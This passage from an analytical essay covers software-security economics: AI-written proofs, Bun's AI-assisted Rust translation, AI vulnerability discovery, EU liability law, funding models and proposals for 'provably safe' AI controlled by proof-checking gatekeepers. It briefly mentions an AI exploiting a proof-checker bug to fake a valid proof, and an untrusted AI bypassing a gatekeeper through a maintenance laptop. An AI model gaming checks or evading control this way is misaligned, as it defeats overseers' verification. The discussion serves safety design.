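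This weakens Kleppmann's third reason a little. An AI system under pressure to produce a proof may exploit a bug in the checker, and the resulting file would look like one containing a valid proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) recommends several tests before anyone trusts AI-written Lean code. It adds that nobody had yet run them systematically on OpenAI's collection of 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of which came with such code.

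### Bun's eleven-day move to Rust

Translating old code into a safer language needs no new specification, because the old program already shows what the new one should do. Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, is the largest well-documented case. Its developers had written it in Zig, which leaves memory management to the programmer as C does, and kept having to fix memory errors. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Claude to translate all 535,496 lines in 11 days in May 2026.

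Sumner spent about three hours working out rules for the translation with Claude, then tried them on three of the 1,448 files. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy translated a file, two others looked for mistakes without seeing the first copy's reasoning, and another made the corrections. Sumner merged the result only after it had passed Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks, on every platform.

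The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, or 31 cents per line. Sumner estimates that the job would have taken three engineers a year without AI, and says his team would never have done it. AI therefore made the repair worthwhile, rather than just making an existing plan cheaper. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and uses it in its products, so he had access to an unusually good AI model and a reason to praise it.

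The new version fixed 128 bugs and introduced 19 known regressions, all since repaired. Most of the regressions came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For instance, Zig always runs an instruction placed inside an assertion, which is a check programmers add to catch mistakes, but the Rust equivalent Claude chose is left out of the released program, along with any instruction inside it. In another case, the translation copied an old off-by-one error, but Rust stopped the program instead of letting it write past the end of an array.

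About 27,000 of the 780,000 lines of Rust are in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler can't guarantee memory safety. That is less than 4% of the code, but the Lean FRO attributes about two-thirds of vulnerabilities in Rust software to unsafe code. Bun also relies on large C and C++ components, including its JavaScript engine, its encryption library and the database SQLite. Nobody has proved that the translation is correct, and memory safety would not prevent logical mistakes. Claude models found one such mistake in wolfSSL, an encryption library, that let attackers forge certificates for any website.

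### Finding flaws faster than people fix them

AI has made searching for flaws much cheaper. In Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026), a model wrote test programs for a dozen parts of the original zlib. The model found bugs that appear only when the operating system can't accept data fast enough, a condition the standard tests did not create.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing has searched for vulnerabilities on a larger scale. eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* gives the counts for May 2026, and Anthropic (2026) publishes newer counts on its disclosure dashboard.

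| Count | What it means | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Possible flaws that Claude models found, mostly unchecked by people | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed | Human reviewers judged the flaw real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported | Somebody told the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | The maintainers released a fix, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |

The rows are not successive stages of one process. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without the outside check, so some of those may be false alarms. Thousands of confirmed flaws remain unreported. Anthropic says human review is the rate-limiting step.

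The share of reported flaws with a fix doubled from 6% to 12% in just over five months, but the number without a known fix tripled, from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. Reports arrived at about 21 a day, while maintainers released about 3 fixes a day, up from 1.5 a day in the spring. The true backlog is smaller, because some of the reports were only days old in November and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without telling anyone.

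Most of the fixes seem to be recent. About five months into the project, the security firm VulnCheck counted only 202 fixes, along with 245 findings that Anthropic had withdrawn. If VulnCheck and Anthropic count fixes the same way, maintainers released about two-thirds of the 629 fixes in the last few months.

Outsiders can't yet check most of these numbers. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) called the data fishy in June because so few flaws had fixes and Anthropic withheld the details. Anthropic publishes a code computed from each finding's description, so anyone can later confirm that the company hasn't altered the description. These codes don't show how serious the unpublished flaws are.

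Companies with paid engineers have coped better. Galois reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in one month with the help of AI, more than in the previous 15 months together. In May, Anthropic noted that a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. OpenSSL's developers, by contrast, went from receiving about 9 reports a month to as many as 70, and someone has to check whether each report is right. If checking one takes four hours, checking 70 takes 280 hours, nearly a month of full-time work for two people, before anybody has fixed anything.

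A released fix protects only those who install it. Tuskira, a security firm, estimates that three to five months pass between a private report of a flaw and a fix running in a company's systems (Help Net Security, *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security*). Testing alone commonly takes two to six weeks, because even a good fix can break something else. In the case of the PHP flaws, many operators were running versions too old to receive a fix.

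### Which costs fall and who pays the rest

AI makes finding bugs, translating code and writing proofs cheaper because a machine can check the results. A crash confirms many kinds of bug, a test suite exposes a bad translation, and a proof checker rejects a bad proof. No such test can check whether a specification describes what people want. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026), AI systems verified encryption code from real products, but used libraries of specifications that others had already written. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* found that Claude could complete many difficult steps but still needed an expert to manage the project.

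Suppose a verified library costs $1 million, with $800,000 spent on code and proof and $200,000 on specification and review. If AI cuts the cost of code and proof by 95%, the total falls to $240,000. Even if code and proof were free, the library would still cost $200,000. Now suppose 10,000 firms use the library, and each spends $5,000 on testing and installing the new version. They spend $50 million in total, so the $760,000 saved on code and proof lowers the overall bill by only 1.5%. If the new version behaved exactly like the old one and each firm spent only $100 to install it, the same saving would lower the overall bill by 38%, from $2 million to $1.24 million.

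The example favours the optimists only where a replacement causes users almost no trouble. It also shows why deciding who pays matters as much as the total:

| Work | Effect of AI on cost | Who gains from paying |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for flaws | Large fall | Software owners, AI companies seeking publicity, and attackers |
| Translation | Large fall where good tests exist | The owner, if it uses or sells the program |
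| Proof | Large fall for some kinds of code | Every user, with only a small share going to the payer |
| Specification | Smaller fall | Every user and every later project |
| Reviewing and releasing fixes | Uncertain | Mostly users, while maintainers do the work |
| Testing and installing | Uncertain | The operator, and others whom a break-in would harm |

An attacker who finds a flaw keeps the profit, so cheaper searches for flaws can become dangerous without outside funding. Cheaper proof helps defenders more if the price falls far enough for a single firm to pay it, which in the earlier example of a free library meant less than $20,000 a year. Until then, the library remains a public good that nobody pays for, even at the lower price.

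AI companies currently pay for many of the proofs because the results advertise their models. They may lose interest once proving more libraries no longer makes news. One forum writer asked who would then pay to find and fix most vulnerabilities in open-source software. Using a rough model, he estimated the cost at $1.9 billion, with a 90% range from $31 million to $168 billion, and he thought the estimate left out some of the human work.

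### What would settle the dispute

Small verified components have already replaced unverified ones. Firefox has included encryption routines from HACL*, a verified library, since 2017. People wrote the proofs for these routines, which have short mathematical specifications and few connections to other code, so this example doesn't show that larger components can be replaced the same way.

A better test would be a verified replacement for all of OpenSSL or for PHP's engine. Its developers would publish how much money and time the whole project took, including the hours people spent on the specification and review. People who had not written the proof would check the specification, and outside testers with AI tools would attack the finished program. The major Linux distributions would then have to install it by default. The developers would also have to keep the proof up to date through a few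 years of new features.

If such a replacement failed because nobody could agree on its specification, or because each new feature took people months to prove, the sceptics would be right about what makes correct software expensive. If it were free, fast and secure but still attracted few users, the cost of proof would not be the main obstacle. The reason would be either that old programs depend on the old component's quirks or that operators don't think better security is worth the trouble of switching.

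Signal may provide an early answer. Its developers are working with the Lean FRO and Tegmark's Beneficial AI Foundation to verify the app's protocol and Rust code. Signal controls both the library and the app, so it could adopt the result without persuading thousands of other companies. The project could therefore show whether AI can keep a proof up to date in a product that people use, though it would tell us little about whether users of a shared library would switch to a verified version.

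## Whether law, public money or large firms can correct the incentives

A verified replacement for OpenSSL or PHP would need maintenance for as long as people used it, and few users would have a reason to pay for that. Governments and companies have tried holding suppliers responsible for flaws, buying only secure products, pooling money for shared code, and putting several layers of the computing stack under one owner.

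Germany's public fund for open-source software helped pay for PHP's 2024 audit, but the project took two years to fix a weakness the auditors had found. A good remedy therefore has to fund maintenance as well as finding bugs. It should also improve several layers together, because attackers can often bypass a single strong layer.

### European rules for manufacturers

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers most hardware and software sold in the EU. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers may not release a product with known exploitable vulnerabilities. They must also provide free security updates for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. Before they pay, buyers must be able to see when this support ends, which gives them one sign of quality to compare. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according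 to ITPro's *Cyber Resilience Act*.

Reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. A manufacturer that learns of attackers exploiting a flaw in its product has 24 hours to warn the authorities and 72 hours to send details. It must send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

The Act also addresses free riding. A manufacturer that builds OpenSSL into a router must check that it doesn't make the router insecure. If the manufacturer finds a flaw in OpenSSL, it must tell the maintainers, and if it has written a fix, it must share the code with them. Every user then benefits from work that one company's customers paid for. But the company doesn't have to pay the maintainers, so it can still hope that others will do most of the work. *Two-Thirds of Open Source Community Unaware of Cyber Resilience Act* (Muncaster, 2026) reports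 on a survey in which 51% of respondents relied passively on others' fixes. The survey also put the cost of keeping a private, modified copy of open-source software at $258,000 per release, which may persuade some companies to contribute their changes instead.

Open-source developers feared that the Act would make volunteers responsible for other people's products. The final version exempts free software that its makers do not monetise, and a project may accept donations as long as nobody intends to make a profit. Foundations that support software for commercial use, probably including the PHP Foundation, are "stewards" with lighter duties. They need a written security policy and must cooperate with regulators, who cannot fine them. The original wording omitted only the largest fines from this exemption, and the European Union's *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2025) added them.

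In *Cyber Resilience Act*, Fermigier (2026) thinks the final text and the official guidance of July 2026 do spare individual contributors. He also lists what was still missing that September, including the official technical standards and a planned scheme for certifying the security of free software. Such a scheme could prevent a lot of duplicated work. If 1,000 manufacturers each spent $5,000 checking the same library, the total would be $5 million, more than twice the yearly cost of the team in the earlier example that could fix the library.

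Suppliers raise practical objections. One told ITPro that a component's maker has to secure it before knowing what product it will end up in. This is the problem of mismatched assumptions that Basin and Capkun described, and a legal duty does not solve it. Another said the average product contains more than 180 external components, so many companies will struggle to work out within 24 hours which of their products a flaw affects. The Cybersecurity Coalition's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* welcomes one concession to industry, changes that make routine security fixes less likely to trigger heavy paperwork.

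The Act provides for upkeep better than most remedies because manufacturers must fund repairs from their sales. It also makes one company responsible for every layer inside its product. But the duty to repair ends with the support period, although Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* notes that the duty to report continues. Products already on the market in December 2027 are exempt from most of the rules unless the manufacturer substantially changes them. The Act doesn't cover ordinary websites, so it would not have made the operators of old PHP sites upgrade. Nobody can yet tell whether it reduces attacks, and the European Commission's first evaluation is not due until December 2030.

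The EU may still simplify incident reporting. In March 2026 it was considering a single portal for the reports that several of its laws require, according to Alston & Bird.

### Who pays for the damage

Manufacturers will also face more claims for damages. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the 1985 product liability rules and treats software as a product. Lawmakers corrected the starting date in May 2026, and the directive now applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026.

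An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that its maker was careless. A missing security update can make a product defective if the manufacturer could have supplied one. No licence can exclude this liability, and an attacker's part in the harm does not reduce it. The maker of a defective component is liable too, so a router company can try to recover its costs from its firmware supplier. Small software suppliers can negotiate a contract that protects them from such claims by the manufacturer.

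The Directive covers only death and injury, damage to property that isn't purely for work, and the destruction or corruption of private data. If an attack through a weak router shut down a hospital, a patient injured as a result could claim from the router's maker, but the hospital could not claim for lost income. If a thief copied the online shop's order histories without altering them, the customers would have to rely on data protection law. Non-commercial free software is exempt, but a manufacturer that builds it into a product is liable for the result.

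Liability can change a supplier's decision even if it covers only part of the harm to other people. In the earlier example, a $100,000 change prevented $300,000 in losses, of which only $50,000 was the firm's own. The firm would break even on the change if it had to bear 20% of the other $250,000. European suppliers may not have to bear that much, because most losses from cyberattacks fall on businesses and the Directive gives businesses no claim.

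Manufacturers also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That defence may be harder to argue when an AI model can find the flaw in an afternoon.

The United States has no similar law. The Biden administration proposed one in 2023, but Congress did not pass it. Pillsbury's *Biden Administration Proposes Cyber Strategy Shift* says the law would have restricted liability disclaimers while protecting suppliers that met certain standards. Dempsey (2025) acknowledged that one would normally assume the change of president had ended the effort, but argued that more secure software would serve the new administration's goals.

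In its March 2026 cyber strategy, the Trump administration promises to "address liability" in a passage, quoted by CPO Magazine, about reducing the burden of regulation. That could mean more liability for software makers or more protection from it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy* observes that the previous strategy called for working with companies to make products more secure, while the new one suggests that companies will confront attackers directly. For now, American customers depend on their contracts and on lawsuits like Delta's.

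### The Orange Book and the VAX security kernel

A government can also demand better security as a customer. In 1983 the US Department of Defense published criteria for rating the security of computer systems, known as the Orange Book. The ratings ran from D, for systems that met none of the higher standards, through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1. A C2 system needed individual logins and a record of what each user did. For A1, the vendor had to specify the design formally and show that the design obeyed a security policy. A1 did not require a proof about the code itself, of the kind the seL4 team later produced.

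The ratings let buyers see how secure a product was, which was otherwise hidden from them. A government centre evaluated products without charging the vendor, so vendors could not shop around for a lenient evaluator. The Defense Department hoped that manufacturers would build secure systems once buyers could recognise them.

Digital Equipment Corporation, then one of the largest computer makers, took up the offer. In 1981 it began work on the VAX security kernel, a hypervisor designed for an A1 rating. The kernel let one VAX computer run several copies of Digital's ordinary operating systems, so customers could keep their existing programs, and it kept secret material in one copy from leaking into another. Digital also made the processor and altered its internal code to support the kernel. By late 1989 outside customers were testing the kernel.

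Digital cancelled the kernel in 1990, before selling any copies. Steven Lipner, who led the project, later gave weak demand as a main reason. Export controls would have made foreign sales difficult. The kernel also lacked support for Ethernet, which customers had come to expect during its development, and assurance work slowed every change.

The government was supposed to be the main customer. A 1987 policy called for C2 systems across much of the government by 1992, but many agencies kept buying unrated products because an evaluation could take years, and the rated version was often out of date by the time the evaluation finished. The policy did have some effect at the lower levels. Many vendors, including Microsoft, obtained C2 ratings, which mostly required them to add features rather than prove anything.

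American purchasing rules have since become looser. After attackers reached government networks through SolarWinds software in 2020, suppliers had to sign a standard form about how they developed their software. *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026) left each agency to decide what to ask for. The memo, quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified*, criticises the form for putting compliance ahead of "genuine security investments" and for ignoring insecure hardware. The memo is right about hardware, since the form dealt with only some of the layers. But agencies may still use the form, as SC Media's *The Trump administration’s recent OMB memo walks back important secure-by-design concepts* points out. A supplier facing different requirements from different agencies has less reason to pay for one expensive improvement.

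A firm promise to buy could do more than a rating. In the CHERI example, a chip maker and a software company must each invest £50 million. Each earns £80 million if both invest, but nothing if it invests alone. Suppose a government promised to buy £55 million worth of either company's product if the other failed to invest. Each company would then make at least £5 million by investing, so both would invest at once and the government would never have to pay. The promise works only if the companies believe it, and Digital's experience gives them a reason to be careful.

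### Funds for shared code

After Heartbleed, about a dozen technology companies set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative, and each pledged at least $100,000 a year for three years. The money paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and an outside audit. Over the following years, the OpenSSL project cleaned up its old code, published a release schedule and added support for a new encryption standard. This is good evidence that a few salaries can make a large difference to a neglected library, though OpenSSL had also become famous and received other help.

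The weakness was the three-year pledge, because a library needs upkeep for decades. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body that belongs to the Linux Foundation, took over the work in 2020. Other funders have since joined in:

| Source of money | Started or announced | Known sum |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereign Tech Agency (German government) | 2022 | more than €20 million for about 60 projects by late 2024 |
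| Alpha-Omega (Microsoft and Google, later also Amazon) | 2022 | $5 million to begin with |
| AI and technology companies, through the Linux Foundation | March 2026 | $12.5 million |
| Anthropic, alongside Project Glasswing | April 2026 | $4 million in donations |

The Sovereign Tech Agency comes closest to paying for maintenance. It hires developers to do maintenance that no single company would order, and it pays individual maintainers through a fellowship. Alpha-Omega has paid for security staff at organisations such as the Python Software Foundation. Both support many separate projects, but neither can make a phone company or a chip maker make matching changes to its products.

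These sums are small for software that so many companies use, and unevenly spread. Help Net Security's *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* compares the Linux Foundation's 2024 revenue of $292 million with the Apache Software Foundation's $2.4 million. Anthropic gave Apache $1.5 million of the $4 million it donated, equal to more than 60% of Apache's 2024 revenue. A project that depends on one such gift is in trouble if the donor loses interest.

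Projects also need more than money. The same article summarises the views of six specialists writing for a policy council of the Association for Computing Machinery, who want projects to put more effort into documentation and into working out what their users need, because people still have to agree on those needs. After the PHP shutdowns, Quintin (2026) wrote in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source* that corporations should contribute people as well as money.

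### The coalitions of 2026

In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained that the kernel's private security list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because many researchers used the same AI tools and reported the same flaws. Infosecurity Magazine describes several attempts to help maintainers handle the growing number of reports.

The American government launched Gold Eagle in July to collect reports of vulnerabilities and coordinate repairs. A central clearing house could spare maintainers from duplicate reports, which individual researchers have little reason to prevent. But the White House said the programme would use "existing authorities and resources", so it doesn't seem to include new money for the maintainers who must write and review the repairs.

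The Linux Foundation announced Akrites at the end of June, with partners including Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business, Cisco and Google. It is meant to create a shared team to respond to flaws in open-source software and a standard, confidential way to report them. A permanent team could help maintain the software if the partners keep paying for it.

IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat committed $5 billion and 20,000 of their engineers to Project Lightwell. If the money covers those engineers' wages, it comes to $250,000 each, perhaps enough for a year or two of work. A customer can report a flaw in the old software version it uses and get a fix for that version, while Red Hat coordinates the fix with the original project. This maintenance suits companies that cannot easily upgrade.

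Chainguard, a software security company, runs Athena, whose members pool the flaws they find. Chainguard repairs the flaws in private versions of the software, which members can use before the flaws become public. Its chief executive said in July that Athena had processed more than 40,000 vulnerabilities, 42% of them serious, but didn't say how many the company had repaired.

A club solves the free-rider problem because firms that do not join have to wait for protection. Banks that would give little to a foundation may pay well to be protected early. Everyone outside the club stays exposed for longer and may face attackers who have found the same flaw. A longer wait makes membership worth more, which gives the club a conflict of interest similar to that of firms that bought vulnerabilities in 2006.

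### A proposal for charities

Philanthropists could pay for work that no company would profit from. The 2026 essay *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* advises them on how to fund formal verification before AI makes serious attacks cheap. It predicts that attackers will gain more from AI than defenders, at least for a while.

The author advises against simply paying AI start-ups to generate verified replacements for popular open-source programs. Much of what those programs are supposed to do exists only in old emails, bug reports and the habits of their users, so an AI system would lack a full specification to prove its code against. The author recommends that charities instead fund training programmes around the world, experts to work inside companies and cities, libraries of specifications that many projects could reuse, and rewards for finding errors in proof tools. The author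 recently used an AI model to look for such errors in five popular tools and found confirmed ones in four.

Some readers questioned the warning about specifications. Adam Chlipala, a formal verification researcher at MIT whom the essay names as a possible leader of such an effort, replied that recovering old specifications won't matter much in the long run. He would rather replace larger systems entirely, since a whole power plant has a simpler purpose than one of its control programs. Another reader thought some useful specifications are already easy to write, such as a rule that no program inside a sandbox may change a file outside it. Chlipala also expected university research groups to train more capable people than AI safety fellowships do.

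Trained people and reusable specifications would help with every layer, and the essay also calls for verified compilers and precise models of real chips. It is weaker on upkeep, because when an expert leaves after a year at a hospital supplier, the supplier has to maintain the proof. The essay gives no budget. Its author helped to create one fellowship in this field and would like to run the rewards programme, and discloses both.

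### One owner for several layers

A company that owns several layers doesn't have to wait for other suppliers, and it keeps the whole gain from an improvement, as in the example of the firmware and kernel suppliers. It also sets prices differently. Suppose a chip and an operating system are useless without each other, cost nothing to copy, and have no rivals. At a combined price of P dollars, 100 − P people will buy them.

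A single owner who charges P earns P(100 − P), which is greatest when P is $50. If the chip maker charges p and a separate supplier charges q, the chip maker earns p(100 − p − q), so its best price is (100 − q)/2. The same reasoning applies to the other supplier, so both charge $33.33 and buyers pay $66.67 in total. The total is higher than $50 because neither supplier takes into account the sales that the other loses when it raises its own price.

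Now suppose better security makes the pair worth $10 more to every buyer, so 110 − P people will buy at a price of P.

| | Profit before | Profit after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One owner | $2,500 | $3,025 | $525 |
| Each of two suppliers | $1,111 | $1,344 | $233 |

If the improvement costs $400, the single owner will pay for it. Neither supplier will do so alone, although together they would gain $467.

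Apple's memory protection fits this pattern, since Apple designed the chip, the operating system and the development tools together. Cloud companies can do the same. In December 2025 Amazon announced that it had formally verified a small component that keeps customers' virtual machines isolated from each other on servers with its Graviton5 processors, though the claim is Amazon's own. The online shop could benefit from this component without knowing it exists.

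Single ownership passes both tests better than any other remedy. The owner can change several layers in one product generation, and its customers pay for upkeep whenever they buy a new phone or renew their server rental. But it has no duty to help anyone else. Apple's chips don't protect people who use other phones, and the shop on Amazon's servers may still run an old version of PHP.

The price comparison also depends on the suppliers having no rivals. If several companies made the chip, competition would push its price towards cost, and the maker of the operating system would charge about $50. Buyers would then pay no more than they would to a single owner, and they could pay much less if the operating system had competitors too. They lose the chance of that lower price if a single owner shuts out rivals in the name of security.

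The US Justice Department made a similar complaint when it sued Apple in March 2024. It accused the company of using privacy and security as an excuse for restrictions that protect its profits, which Apple denies. Some restrictions probably both improve security and protect profits, and outsiders find it hard to separate the two effects because Apple knows far more about its own security than a court or a customer does.

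Concentrating ownership in one firm can also increase security risk. In 2003, Dan Geer and several other security specialists argued that Microsoft's dominance was dangerous because a single flaw in Windows could expose most of the world's computers at once. They wanted governments to keep any one system from becoming so common. But limiting a system's market share would also reduce its owner's incentive to pay for costly improvements, because the cost would be spread over fewer customers.

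## What provably safe AI would require of the layers beneath it

None of these remedies has yet led to a commercially available computer with a proof for every layer, from the chip to the application. Some plans for controlling powerful AI assume that such computers will exist. Under these plans, people don't have to trust the AI system, because a much simpler machine requires a proof of safety before it lets the AI do anything dangerous.

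### A proof before every action

A proof can be extremely hard to find but is easy to check. A program that checks proofs in the Metamath language needs only 300 lines of Python. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, base their plan on this difference. They argue that no AI system can prove a false statement, however intelligent it becomes, so people who don't understand an AI can still control it with a checker they understand.

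First, an AI system works out how to do a task, for instance by training a neural network. An AI system then turns that knowledge into an ordinary program and attaches a machine-checkable proof that the program meets its specification. Attaching such a proof to a program is called proof-carrying code, an idea the computer scientist George Necula introduced in the 1990s. Finally, powerful hardware everywhere runs only programs that have valid proofs. People decide on the specification with help from AI, and the AI is never allowed to write the proof checker.

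The same kind of check can control physical devices. In one example, terrorists use AI to design a virus, pay a laboratory to make it and spread it with drones. The design software, the chips it runs on, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each work only if given a proof, so the terrorists would have to get past all four checks.

Tegmark and Omohundro call this the only path to controllable AI and support the claim with a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel. If a safety property has no proof, they argue, there must be a way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AI may find that way. But a proof can exist without anybody being able to find it, so a system can be safe even though nobody has managed to prove it. One kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, and the shortest proof about a program might have to deal with a vast number of them separately. The argument is better as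 a reason to want a proof when the attacker is very capable than as support for the claim that this is the only path.

The plan also depends heavily on hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro quote a lock-picking expert's remark that security is only as good as its weakest link. Their list of unsolved problems includes a mathematical framework for secure hardware, proofs that a device will detect tampering, and trustworthy sensors. Their examples of existing protection include Apple's secure enclaves and Intel's SGX, a protected area inside a processor. In 2018 Frank Piessens and colleagues extracted secret keys from SGX with an attack related to Spectre.

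### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a broader family of methods. The group of 17 includes Tegmark, Omohundro and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They object that testing can find bad behaviour but can't show that there is no more. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. The group would like AI developers to guarantee an upper limit on the probability of harm, as engineers do for other dangerous machines.

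A guaranteed safe AI system, as they define it, needs three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier shows that the AI, or one of its outputs, meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes. The verifier may produce a complete proof, an upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of that limit that improves with more computation.

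The AI can remain a neural network that nobody understands, because the verifier can check each output separately. Tegmark and Omohundro had expected to replace most powerful neural networks with ordinary programs before using them.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0, where there is no model, to level 5, where the guarantee holds in every possible world and so needs no model. A machine-learned simulator that nobody can inspect is at level 1, a model that human experts have fully audited is at level 3, and one proven to follow from the laws of physics is at level 4. They rank specifications from level 0 to level 7. A handwritten rule about one limited property is at level 3, and a level 7 specification would encode everything people might want in every situation.

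### A tank, a pump and an untrusted AI

Suppose an AI system controls a pump that fills a 10-metre-high chemical tank. Once a minute, the AI chooses a pump speed u between 0 (off) and 1 (full speed). A small separate computer, the gatekeeper, controls the pump's power and accepts a command only if it comes with a valid proof. Otherwise, the gatekeeper turns the pump off.

The specification is that the liquid must never rise above 10 metres. According to the world model, the pump raises the level by at most 0.5 metres a minute at full speed, and nothing else raises it. Workers may draw off liquid at any rate, including none. The model also assumes that the sensor's reading, r, is within 0.1 metres of the true level. The AI must therefore prove that

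r + 0.1 + 0.5u ≤ 10

If the sensor reads 9.6 metres, the AI can prove that half speed is safe, because the level can reach at most 9.95 metres. At a speed of 0.8 the level might reach 10.1 metres, so there is no valid proof and the gatekeeper refuses the command. The check doesn't depend on how the AI chose the speed, or on whether it was trying to flood the plant.

Suppose the sensor sticks at 9 metres while the true level is 9.9. The AI can prove that the level will not exceed 9.6 metres with the pump at full speed, and the gatekeeper correctly accepts the proof. If nobody draws off any liquid, a minute of pumping raises the level to 10.4 metres, and the tank overflows.

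Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for such errors. If the world model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each of n steps, the specification holds in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A year has 525,600 minutes, so if the chance of an error is one in a million each minute, the operator can guarantee only a 59% chance of a year without an overflow. A guarantee of 99.95% would require an error rate of one in a billion per minute. The true chance of a safe year may be higher, but the operator can't conclude that from the proof.

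### What has to be right

The gatekeeper's lower layers are closer to being fully verified than those of an ordinary server, because the gatekeeper does so little. For most of these parts, researchers have proved at least one example correct, or proved a useful property of it. In 2018, Amazon's engineers and academic colleagues reported a proof that the initial boot code in the company's data centres is memory-safe. In 2022, another group presented Candle, a version of the proof assistant HOL Light that is proved correct down to its machine code.

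| Part | What must be true for the tank | Proofs that exist | Agreed specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | It adds and compares numbers correctly | Parts of many commercial chips, some simple processors | For instructions, but not for timing or electrical interference |
| Firmware | It starts the right checker with the right settings | Memory safety of Amazon's first boot code | None in general |
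| Operating system | It keeps other programs away from the pump | seL4, on one processor core | For seL4, but not for all of Linux or Windows |
| Compiler | It translates the checker correctly | CompCert | For most of C |
| Proof checker | It rejects every invalid proof | Candle | Yes, the rules of its logic |
| Safety specification | It rules out every accident the owner cares about | None possible, since the owner's wishes are not mathematical | For narrow limits, but not for "harm" |
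| World model | Nothing raises the level faster than the model allows | Some models, but only against more detailed models | None for people or economies |
| Sensor | It reads within 0.1 metres of the true level | An open problem for Tegmark and Omohundro | For normal use, but not under attack |

Separate proofs may still rest on assumptions that don't match. In 2021 Adam Chlipala and colleagues at MIT dealt with this for a very small device, which switches a light on or off when it receives a network message. They proved the application, the drivers, the compiler and a simple processor correct as a single system. The proof ended at the processor's design, so it did not cover the physical circuit or the lamp. This method might work for a gatekeeper for one pump, but a server that runs a large AI model is far more complicated.

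More proof work can't settle the questions in the last three rows, because a proof compares one mathematical description with another. Engineers can only measure how fast the real pump fills the tank, and the model becomes wrong if a mechanic fits a stronger pump. The specification might also omit something, such as a pipe that bursts when the pump runs against a closed valve.

The system as a whole must meet two further conditions. The gatekeeper must control the only route to the pump, or an AI that breaks into a maintenance laptop could start the pump without a proof. Anyone who relies on the proof also needs to know that it describes the program the gatekeeper is actually running.

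### Whether the physical world allows such proofs

Andrew Dickson objected to these proposals in 2024, arguing that nobody has a proof of this kind for any comparable physical system, although one would be very valuable. He thinks physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules to reason from. He believes scientists would have to simulate an entire human body at the level of molecules to predict how dangerous a virus is.

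Omohundro agreed that the rarity of formal methods is some evidence of serious obstacles. But he expected the need for proofs to grow as attackers become more dangerous, and proofs to become easier to produce as AI gets better at mathematics. He also pointed out that engineers can design new systems to be easy to verify, so they don't have to verify existing ones. As for the missing rules, he cited the physicist Sean Carroll's argument that the known laws of physics cover everything in ordinary life.

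The known laws of physics help less than this suggests. Engineers learn how a pump behaves by measuring it, and nobody has derived the details of how water freezes from particle physics alone. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even a perfect model of physics couldn't tell whether a molecule is poisonous without facts about human cells. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes an older worry from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel that a proof may lose its relevance when physicists next revise their theories, though for most machines a worn valve is a more likely problem than new physics.

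Dickson's argument from the lack of examples is harder to answer. The lack of a proof for a free library like OpenSSL is weak evidence that one is infeasible, because nobody could collect most of the benefit. That explanation is weaker for an aircraft or a car, where one company sells the whole machine and loses a lot of money if it crashes. Engineers routinely write specifications for controllers and can prove that a robot will avoid collisions in a given model of its surroundings, but they have not extended this work to a whole car among unpredictable people.

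Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a researcher at Anthropic, attended the workshop where the group drafted the 2024 paper, but he doesn't believe its main claims. He mainly objects that proof moves the difficulty into the world model, which somebody still has to get right although reality is complicated and partly unknown. He also complained that advocates talk about simple, closed settings when they argue the method is feasible, and about the dangers of general AI when they argue it is necessary. He called the method "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration.

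Nora Ammann, another of the 17, replied that a world model has to be accurate but needn't be exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the exact temperature. Similarly, the tank's model doesn't predict how much liquid the workers draw off. Ammann would add a monitor that compares new measurements with the model and switches to a cautious backup controller if they don't match. If the backup is reliable, the verifier may need to check only a couple of steps ahead, to make sure the backup could still prevent an accident.

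This is sound engineering, but loose models make monitoring harder. A monitor on the tank would not detect the stuck sensor, because the reading would also stay constant if the workers were drawing off liquid as fast as the pump added it. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of monitoring, but remarks that monitoring would be pointless if people really believed they had a guarantee.

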